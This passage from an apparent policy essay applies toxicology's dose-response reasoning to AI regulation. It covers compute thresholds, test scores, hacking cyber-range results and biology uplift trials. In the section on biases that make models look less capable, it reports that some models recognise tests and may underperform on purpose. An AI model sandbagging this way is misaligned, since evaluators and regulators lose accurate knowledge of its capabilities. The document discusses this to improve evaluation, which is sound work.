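The benefit has probably shrunk as well. In a 2024 Cochrane review, Zipporah Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues estimated that in studies since 1975, when fluoride toothpaste became common, fluoridation spared the average child about a quarter of one decayed, missing or filled baby tooth. The estimate from older studies was almost two. Fluoridated water adds less now because children also get protection from toothpaste.

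### How exposure error affects a narrow range

When the suspected harmful dose is only twice the helpful one, errors in measuring exposure can be as large as the gap between them. Americans get about 40–70% of their fluoride from water and most of the rest from food, tea and toothpaste. If two children drink equal amounts of the same water, and it supplies 70% of one child's fluoride but 40% of the other's, the second child takes in 75% more fluoride. A study that measured only fluoride from water would record the same exposure for both.

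Scientists can measure fluoride in the body instead, but Dishaw and colleagues describe problems with each method. Urine and blood mostly reflect recent exposure. Nail clippings cover a longer period, but people differ in how much fluoride their nails take up. Bone would be more informative, but researchers can rarely justify taking samples from children or pregnant women.

Such errors can distort the curve in either direction. Suppose fluoride has no effect on IQ up to 1.5 mg per litre and lowers it steadily above that. If exposure estimates are off by up to 0.5, the children recorded at 1.2 will include some whose true exposure is 1.7. Those children will slightly lower the group's average IQ, and harm will seem to begin below 1.5. If harm instead increases in a straight line from zero, random errors flatten the estimated line and make harm at 0.7 harder to detect. A regulator who sees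 a weak effect at low doses cannot tell from the curve alone which of these errors has occurred.

Another problem is that some safety values rest on old data. Dishaw and colleagues list four official values for fluoride that rest on a single study of children's teeth, published by H. Trendley Dean in 1942, before toothpaste contained fluoride. People whose water has the same fluoride concentration now take in more fluoride in total.

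The four agencies also read Dean's data differently. California started from 1 mg per litre, the highest level without an observed effect. EFSA counted even mild fluorosis and got 1.4, Health Canada counted moderate and severe cases and got 1.56, and the EPA counted only severe cases and got 1.87. None of them divided the result by an uncertainty factor. The spread comes largely from judgments about when a mark on a tooth counts as harm. It is about as wide as the gap between the recommended level and the suspected threshold for effects on IQ.

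### How to tell whether a curve really turns

With nutrients, regulators know from biology that there are two processes. It is harder to judge a substance when the only sign of a turn is a bend in the data. The review behind the opinion by More and colleagues applied six checks to each apparent turn:

1. Could random variation around a flat line, meaning no effect at all, explain it?
2. Could random variation around a curve that only rises or only falls explain it?
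3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve steeper than is biologically plausible?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

A data set passes a check if the answer is no. The reviewers used statistical tests for the first two checks and inspected the plotted data for the others. Only 10 of the 179 animal data sets passed all six checks, but another 36 passed five.

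The reviewers had searched for publications that reported signs of a turn, so the result measures how often reported turns pass the checks. The share of all dose-response curves that have a real turn could be quite different. The checks can also reject real turns. In three experiments, mice or rats became more active after moderate doses of caffeine and less active after the highest doses. All three failed the third check because the fall depended on a single dose group. Still, More and colleagues accepted these turns as real. Different laboratories had found the same shape, which pharmacologists explain by the fact that caffeine blocks one kind of receptor at low doses and acts on other targets at high ones.

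They also rejected some turns that had strong statistical support. Two data sets on early signs of liver cancer in rats, one for the pesticide DDT and one for a related chemical, passed five checks. A separate method, which simulates thousands of curves from the same data, put the probability of a real turn above 75% for each. The experts who examined the data saw no turn in either set. Statistics can rule out many false turns, but repeated results and a known mechanism are stronger evidence than any score from a single experiment.

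A limit is not always harder to set when a substance's effect really does reverse as the dose rises. Tropane alkaloids, plant poisons that contaminate food, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at high ones. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart, so the limit protects against both effects.

### The dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals

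The question matters most for chemicals that interfere with hormones. Regulators usually test high doses and work downwards, assuming that lower doses do less harm. In a 2012 review, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues argued that this assumption fails for such chemicals. Hormones act at tiny concentrations, and cells exposed to a lot of a hormone may reduce their receptors for it. A chemical that imitates the hormone could then have an effect at a low dose that disappears at a higher one, and high-dose tests would miss that effect. The Endocrine Society, the main professional body for hormone researchers, took a similar position in its 2015 scientific statement.

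In a 2013 draft evaluation, the EPA accepted that some dose-response curves change direction, but it considered them uncommon and unlikely to make its tests miss harmful effects. More and colleagues also confirmed some examples, particularly for effects that work through receptors, and proposed a procedure for assessing them case by case. Neither saw a reason to abandon the usual methods.

Both sides agree that dose-response curves can change direction, but they disagree about whether this happens for harmful effects at doses low enough to make existing limits unsafe. In 2018 Corinne Hill, Peter Myers and Vandenberg gave examples of such changes below the dose at which tests had found no harm, and even below official safe doses. The National Research Council reviewed the EPA's draft and found that the agency had not gathered and judged the evidence consistently enough to support its conclusions.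 The EPA may still have been right, but the criticism means that the absence of such changes in standard tests, many of which use only three doses, is weak evidence that there are none.

Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and in the linings of food cans, has been the main test case. In *Non-monotonic dose responses in studies of endocrine disrupting chemicals* (2014), Vandenberg reported turning curves in more than 20% of the bisphenol A experiments she examined. In the review for EFSA, 35 sets of animal data on bisphenol A showed signs of a turn, but none passed all six checks. Much of the disagreement arises because Vandenberg asked how often such curves appear in the literature, while EFSA's reviewers asked how many could not be explained another way.

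In a large US government study published in 2018, researchers gave rats five doses of bisphenol A, the highest 10,000 times the lowest. Among females that received it only until weaning, a type of breast tumour was significantly more common at the lowest dose and at no other. Hill and colleagues cited this as a possible turning curve. Under the third of the six checks, it counts as a single outlying dose group. Only repeating the experiment could show which reading is right.

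In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. The calculation did not use a turning curve. EFSA based it on a different harmful effect, an increase in a type of immune cell in mice, and applied the usual benchmark dose method, which fits only curves that keep rising or keep falling. That gave a starting dose of 8.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram, which EFSA divided by 50.

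Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed which change in the body should count as harm and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. Most disputes about the shape of the dose-response curve could not move a limit nearly that far.

### When a low-dose benefit is an artefact

Some toxicologists believe that many poisons are beneficial in small doses, a pattern called hormesis. A mild stress might prompt cells to repair themselves and leave them healthier than before. Edward Calabrese, its best-known advocate, has collected thousands of examples and argues that regulators should expect this pattern by default. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority set hormesis aside in 2021 because their job is to assess the safety of food, not the benefits of chemicals.

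A measured increase, such as weight gain, is not necessarily a benefit. In one experiment that More and colleagues describe, rats that drank water containing lead gained up to 224 grams, compared with 113 grams for rats given no lead, and the effect reversed at higher doses.

Chance can also easily make a substance look beneficial. Suppose a substance has no effect at any of four low doses, and a researcher compares each dose group with one unexposed group. All five groups are equally likely to be the healthiest, so at least one dosed group will look healthier than the unexposed group four times out of five. Most of these differences will be too small to be statistically significant, but a researcher who searches many experiments for apparent benefits at low doses will find plenty.

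Research on light drinking shows that even very large studies can go wrong. For decades, surveys found that people who drank a little lived longer than people who didn't drink at all, while heavy drinkers died earliest. But many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill, which made abstinence look dangerous. In 2023 Jinhui Zhao and colleagues combined 107 studies with 4.8 million participants, adjusted for this and similar flaws, and found no statistically significant advantage for light drinkers over people who had never drunk.

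Iona Millwood and colleagues had avoided the problem differently in 2019. Many people in East Asia carry gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant, and these variants affect how much people drink regardless of their earlier health. Among Chinese men grouped by how much they said they drank, moderate drinkers had the fewest strokes. But when the researchers grouped the men by how much their genes predicted they would drink, the risk of stroke rose steadily with alcohol, with no dip at moderate levels.

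After decades of research on millions of people, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking lowers the risk of death. In December 2024 a committee of the US National Academies concluded, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers have a lower death rate than people who have never drunk. The committee left former drinkers out of the comparison, but it relied on observational studies, so other differences between the groups, such as income, could still explain the result.

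### Why nutrients are the best model for AI

AI regulators will have far less data than that. Only a few models exist at each capability level, nobody can randomly assign societies to different levels, and no one has yet observed the highest levels. If the case for a limit depended on seeing net benefit rise and then fall, the evidence would come too late or not at all.

The nutrient model treats benefit and harm as separate processes, like deficiency and poisoning, so regulators can use it without identifying a point where one effect reverses. The benefit of an AI system's knowledge of biology comes from researchers who use it to develop medicines, and the main harm would come from attackers who use it to make weapons. Both the benefit and the harm can grow steadily with capability. A regulator can ask at what level researchers get most of what they need and, separately, at what level attackers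 get meaningful help. Hormesis and hormone disruption are poorer models because they involve a single effect that changes direction, so a proposal to apply hormesis to AI behaviour has to show that such a reversal is real.

The analogy is weaker for benefits. Once people have enough zinc, more doesn't help them, so they lose nothing under a cautious upper limit. There is no obvious level of biological capability at which an AI system is good enough, because a better one might cure another disease. Any limit on AI is therefore likely to sacrifice some benefit, and a regulator has to estimate how much. As with fluoride, that will depend on what people could get from other sources.

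Zinc can help and harm the same person, but the researcher who benefits from an AI capability and the attacker who misuses it are usually different people. Regulators can therefore allow vetted laboratories a higher capability level than the general public, an option they lack for drinking water. The limit for magnesium is similarly selective, applying to tablets but not to food. Where regulators cannot separate researchers from attackers, AI may be closer to fluoride, whose useful level is so near the suspected harmful one that the customary safety margin would rule out the useful level too.

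## What plays the part of the dose in AI, and how badly is it measured?

A person's dose of fluoride from tap water depends on the concentration and on how much they drink. In AI, a model's capability level is roughly like the concentration, and its release conditions, meaning who can use it and how, are roughly like the amount people drink. Neither capability nor release conditions have a physical unit, so regulators and developers use stand-ins.

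| Candidate | What it tracks | What it misses | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing work that went into making the model | Better data and better training methods | Lawmakers, to decide which models need scrutiny |
| Test score | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | Skills outside the test or beyond its hardest task | Developers and government institutes |
| Measured uplift | How much better people do with the model than without it | Attackers who differ from the participants | Mainly developers, for biological and chemical weapons |
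| Release condition | Who can reach the capability | The capability itself | Developers, when they decide how to offer a model |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why regulators like it. Nobody can train a model without compute, developers can estimate the amount before they start, and inspectors can verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a compute threshold spares universities and small companies.

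Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Below that level, a plot of arithmetic skill against compute would have been nearly flat.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The European Union's AI Act also counts later training and the production of artificial training data, so two honest reports about the same model can give different totals.

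The larger problem is that a given amount of compute produces more capability every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, three years from now a developer could match today's model with a sixteenth of the compute.

Other estimates differ a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on them and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. They found that better data made compute 12 times as productive over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as productive. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, whereas a doubling every nine months would give 256-fold. To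 keep a compute threshold at a constant capability level, a regulator would have to halve it about every 13 months on the first estimate and every nine months on the second.

Small experiments may also understate progress in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs but much more in big ones. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's AI safety law.

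In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic showed that a model's capability no longer closely follows the compute used to train it. Jared Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

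Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

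The disclosure weakens the case for using compute to decide which models to restrict more than the case for using it to decide which models to test. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed that regulators use compute only to select models for dangerous-capability tests, and impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. The proposal assumed that dangerous capabilities would appear first in the models with the most compute, which now looks doubtful. But a first filter can tolerate a lot of error if regulators set it low, because the errors will then mostly be unnecessary tests rather than dangerous models that go untested. Some alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, are known only after release.

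### Pretraining loss as a substitute for compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike compute, it falls when data and algorithms improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

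But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists examples from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but it scores 137 to o3's 149.

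Anthropic also warns that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare trends between companies but not levels.

### Test scores

Tests measure capability more directly, and governments already rely on them. In July 2026, British and American government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's success rate, with 95% confidence intervals, on a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

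However, a test score has no fixed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts it with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase, but one more point on a test can mean a small improvement or a huge one.

A regulator looking for the peak of a benefit-harm curve, or its break-even point, will find it at the same model on any scale that ranks the models correctly. Suppose that the harm from a capability at level *c* is *c*³, as in the invented example at the start, and that a test also awards *c*³ points. The model at level 4 then scores 64 and the model at level 7 scores 343. Net benefit is still greatest for the first model and still reaches zero for the second. But harm now rises in a straight line with the score, so it no longer appears to accelerate. Inflection points and claims about accelerating harm therefore depend on the scale.

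Toxicologists usually set a safety margin by dividing a dose by a number such as 10. That method does not work for AI because ability has no unit, so a model that scores a tenth of the points on a test does not have a tenth of the ability.

Some researchers combine many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It also finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. If Lewis is right, that finding depends partly on how the index spaces its points.

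An index also averages skills that can develop separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, which found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing attacks on known flaws, but that its lead at finding new ones was less clear.

### Measured uplift

Uplift is closer to what a regulator wants to know, because it shows the difference a model makes to its users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical trial. Novices work through a simulation of the key steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates.

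Such trials need many participants to give a precise answer, and they rarely have enough. In Anthropic's trials on biological weapons, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The company had set a warning level of 2 in advance. It then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later drop could be noise.

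Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, whereas a comparison with today's internet includes all the AI models that are already free to use. The same model can therefore give large uplift by the first standard and almost none by the second. Success at planning on paper also does not prove that someone could do the work in a laboratory.

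### Release condition and expected harm

How a model is released determines which people can use its capabilities, and how many. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as highly capable at hacking in April 2026, for example, it added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. The same model would be more dangerous if anyone could download it, because users could then remove the safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues combine release condition and capability in a model of expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, once for a world with the AI system and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm that AI adds when the system is open to the public through the developer's servers. They then multiply this difference by a factor for the release condition, which is 1 for public access, less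 than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed in 2% of attempts and cause $1 million of harm with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A public AI system raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, so the expected harm rises to $60 million, of which AI has added $40 million. If the developer then cuts criminals' effective access to a tenth by restricting the system to vetted customers, the added harm falls to $4 million.

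A capability test helps estimate only one of these inputs, the probability of success. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack, and the harm per success depends on which targets they choose.

Anterola and colleagues apply the model to cybercrime, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They calculate that public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. Nobody has shown that any existing scheme of vetted access achieves this.

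These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions. They chose the inputs for each type of attack so that the total came to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the numbers that represent release conditions. The $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with this total, so this uncertainty alone puts the added harm anywhere between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one firm claim about amounts, that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm.

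Errors also grow when uncertain numbers are multiplied. If each of three factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel, but a typical error would still be about sevenfold. Anterola and colleagues have not yet calculated how the uncertainty in their inputs affects their result.

The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Almost three quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues believe defenders' use of AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented 75% of that share, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The model does not count other benefits either, so it can supply only the harm side of a benefit-harm curve.

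### Random error in the cyber-range results

Hacking is easier to measure than biology or persuasion, because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and see whether it gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models. They give the interval for GPT-5.5, and the intervals for the other models can be calculated with the same formula.

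| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, so the interval for its success rate is the same as the interval for the illness rate in a toxicity study where none of 10 animals falls ill. Anterola and colleagues put the model's success rate below 5%, but by the same formula, establishing that would take 72 failures in a row.

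Chance could also explain some of the differences between models. If Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap as large as 0 against 2 would appear almost half the time. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would appear about one time in six. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for the gaps between Mythos Preview and the two Opus models. An earlier AISI report gave Mythos Preview a score of 3 out of 10. Two rounds of ten runs with the same model would differ by as much as that score and the later score do more than a third of the time.

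The average number of steps uses more of the data, because it distinguishes a run that failed at step 30 from one that failed at step 3. It suggests real progress from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5. But it gives GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview similar scores, although one completed the attack three times as often as the other. A regulator's choice between steps and completions could therefore determine whether it treats the two models alike.

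Evaluators can easily reduce random error by repeating a test on the same model as often as their budget allows, whereas toxicologists need more animals. With 20 successes in 100 runs instead of 2 in 10, the confidence interval would shrink from 3–56% to 13–29%. But more runs on one cyber range still don't show how a model would do against other networks, so evaluators also need more ranges.

### Errors that make models look less capable

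Bias is error that tends in one direction, and repeating the test does not remove it.

One source of bias is the computing budget, which evaluators set by limiting how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write. On The Last Ones, results improved by up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens might therefore complete about 16 with 100 million and, if the pattern continued, about 22 with a billion. A well-funded attacker can spend more than the evaluators did, so a test with a small budget understates what that attacker could do.

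Limits on time and the number of actions have a similar effect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of hacking skill, allows models 150 or 500 actions, depending on the task, and at most two hours. In recent AISI tests on a harder range, a model's fastest successful attack took more than five hours.

Elicitation is weak when evaluators don't get a model's best performance, for example because they give it poor instructions or unsuitable tools. *AgentCyberRange* pairs most models with software from the companies that developed them, but runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. Those two might do better with software made for them. An attacker who spends months finding the best setup could also get better performance from a model than evaluators who had a week.

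A test becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Anterola and colleagues exclude one well-known hacking test because top models score about 93%, which leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a much better one. Constantin reported in July 2026 that models were outpacing the benchmarks for hacking (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

The harder range had the same problem by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. That result also doesn't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop the model.

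Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then perform below their ability. Evaluators can't easily tell how large this effect is, because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as one that lacks it.

These four biases all make a model look less capable than it is, so they add up. Developers may have little reason to correct them if a rule requires safeguards only once a test has shown a dangerous capability. A developer then benefits from small test budgets, weak elicitation and few runs, much as a chemical manufacturer benefits from a small study when regulators use the NOAEL.

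### Errors that make models look more dangerous

Other errors overstate the danger. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy, and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, which is the right way to measure capability but overstates what a member of the public could do with the released version.

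All these points except the head start concern the step from capability to harm, as does the decision by Anterola and colleagues to leave out AI's help to defenders. Evaluators are therefore more likely to underestimate what a model can do and to overestimate how much damage a given ability leads to. The two tendencies may partly cancel in an estimate of harm, but nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger, so a regulator can't correct for them with a single adjustment.

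Differences between versions of a test can be larger than any of these biases. The best models succeed about 20% of the time on the full version of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a subset, using OpenAI's own setup. For a threshold of 50% on CyberGym to mean anything, a regulator would have to specify the tasks, the software and the budget.

### A proposal to find hormetic limits for AI behaviour

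Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) borrow from toxicology in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*. They suggest treating an AI system's actions like doses of a drug that helps in small amounts and harms in large ones. Here the dose is how often, or how many times, the system repeats an action.

Henry and colleagues' main example is an AI system that makes paperclips. An office worker might want five. Each clip up to the fifth is worth a little less than the one before, and further clips are only a nuisance. If the value of each extra clip keeps falling in a straight line, ten clips are worth about as much as none. Henry and colleagues call the best number (the peak) the hormetic apex, and the number beyond which the total turns harmful (the break-even point) the hormetic limit. Spacing the clips out over time raises both, because the worker uses some up and needs more.

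To calculate the curve, Henry and colleagues adapt a theory of emotion in which each experience brings a short burst of pleasure followed by a weaker but longer negative reaction. When someone repeats the experience too quickly, the negative reactions add up. An AI system would keep a database of such curves. Before acting, it would look up similar actions, estimate a curve for the new action, find its apex and limit, and choose accordingly. If the database contained nothing similar, the system would ask a person to suggest the numbers.

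The method therefore calculates a limit from assumptions about pleasure and displeasure instead of measuring one. Henry and colleagues test it in a computer simulation of paperclip production, using numbers they propose themselves. The simulated curve turns because they built the turn into it. They consider it plausible that all behaviours have such a limit, but concede that defining these limits is challenging. To measure such a limit, researchers would have to record what happens to people as an AI system repeats an action more often, and check whether the benefit reverses.

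Even then, the result would not show what level of capability is dangerous, because a system that writes one harmless email a day and one that designs one pathogen a day have the same dose by this measure. The proposal allows an action to count as harmful from the first repetition, but only if someone has already judged it harmful.

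## At what level does biology knowledge turn from help to danger?

Researchers can study the benefits and harms of an AI model's biology knowledge separately, as they can with zinc. Laboratory results show what scientists gain from a model, and uplift trials measure how much it helps people do work that resembles part of an attack.

### What scientists gain

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, which tested whether its model GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure for copying pieces of DNA. The model suggested changes, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to suggest more. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original.

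In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models can also design new proteins, which scientists usually do with specialised biology models. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, so a useful design has to do the same. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. The news site UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs succeeded. GPT-6.2 supplied sequences and chose candidates with help from specialised models, and a protein that binds is still far from being a medicine.

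Anthropic's models do well at similar work. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given 57 leading specialists a test in which they study a small set of measurements, predict how well other RNA sequences will perform and design better ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its models from the second half of 2026, beat the 90th-percentile human score on the prediction part.

None of these results suggests that the benefit is levelling off. They do suggest that trained people with a laboratory gain the most, since a better cloning procedure is of little use to anyone else. That makes a turning point harder to find, because the most capable attackers would have the same training and equipment.

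### A laboratory trial with novices

Much of the concern about AI and biology has been about people with no training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If novices could apply that knowledge in a laboratory, far more people could make a dangerous virus.

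Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

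The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Three of them formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the internet group's actual success rate, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

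Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little data.

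### The same models on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Participants answered difficult biology questions and solved design and coding problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills typically did one long task each.

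In the main result, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people supplied the answers to most of the tests, so the result also depends heavily on how they happened to use AI.

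### Why the two results differ

Both studies gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. At about the same capability level, uplift was large for one kind of work and small or absent for another.

This is partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing that cells are unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users' opinion of how much the models helped them fell, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

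Novices also have trouble spotting a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The novices also may not have got as much help from the models as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. In the computer study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. More practice might therefore raise uplift without any change in the models. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone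 is not enough.

In a long virology exercise in the computer study, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Participants averaged 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers suspect that the models had mainly been helping people find knowledge, which the paper now provided. The exercise also had other problems, including an instruction they accidentally left out and some refusals by the models, so the result is only a clue to what AI supplied.

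Nobody appears to have published a finished laboratory trial of a later model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial on paper, in which novices wrote a plan with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, although the sample was small and one participant's result was an outlier. The lack of a detectable effect in such a small trial is weak reassurance, as it is with a no-observed-adverse-effect level. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

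### Trials with trained biologists

The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a trial of Anthropic's models with biologists who had PhDs but no experience of weapons. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists have already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

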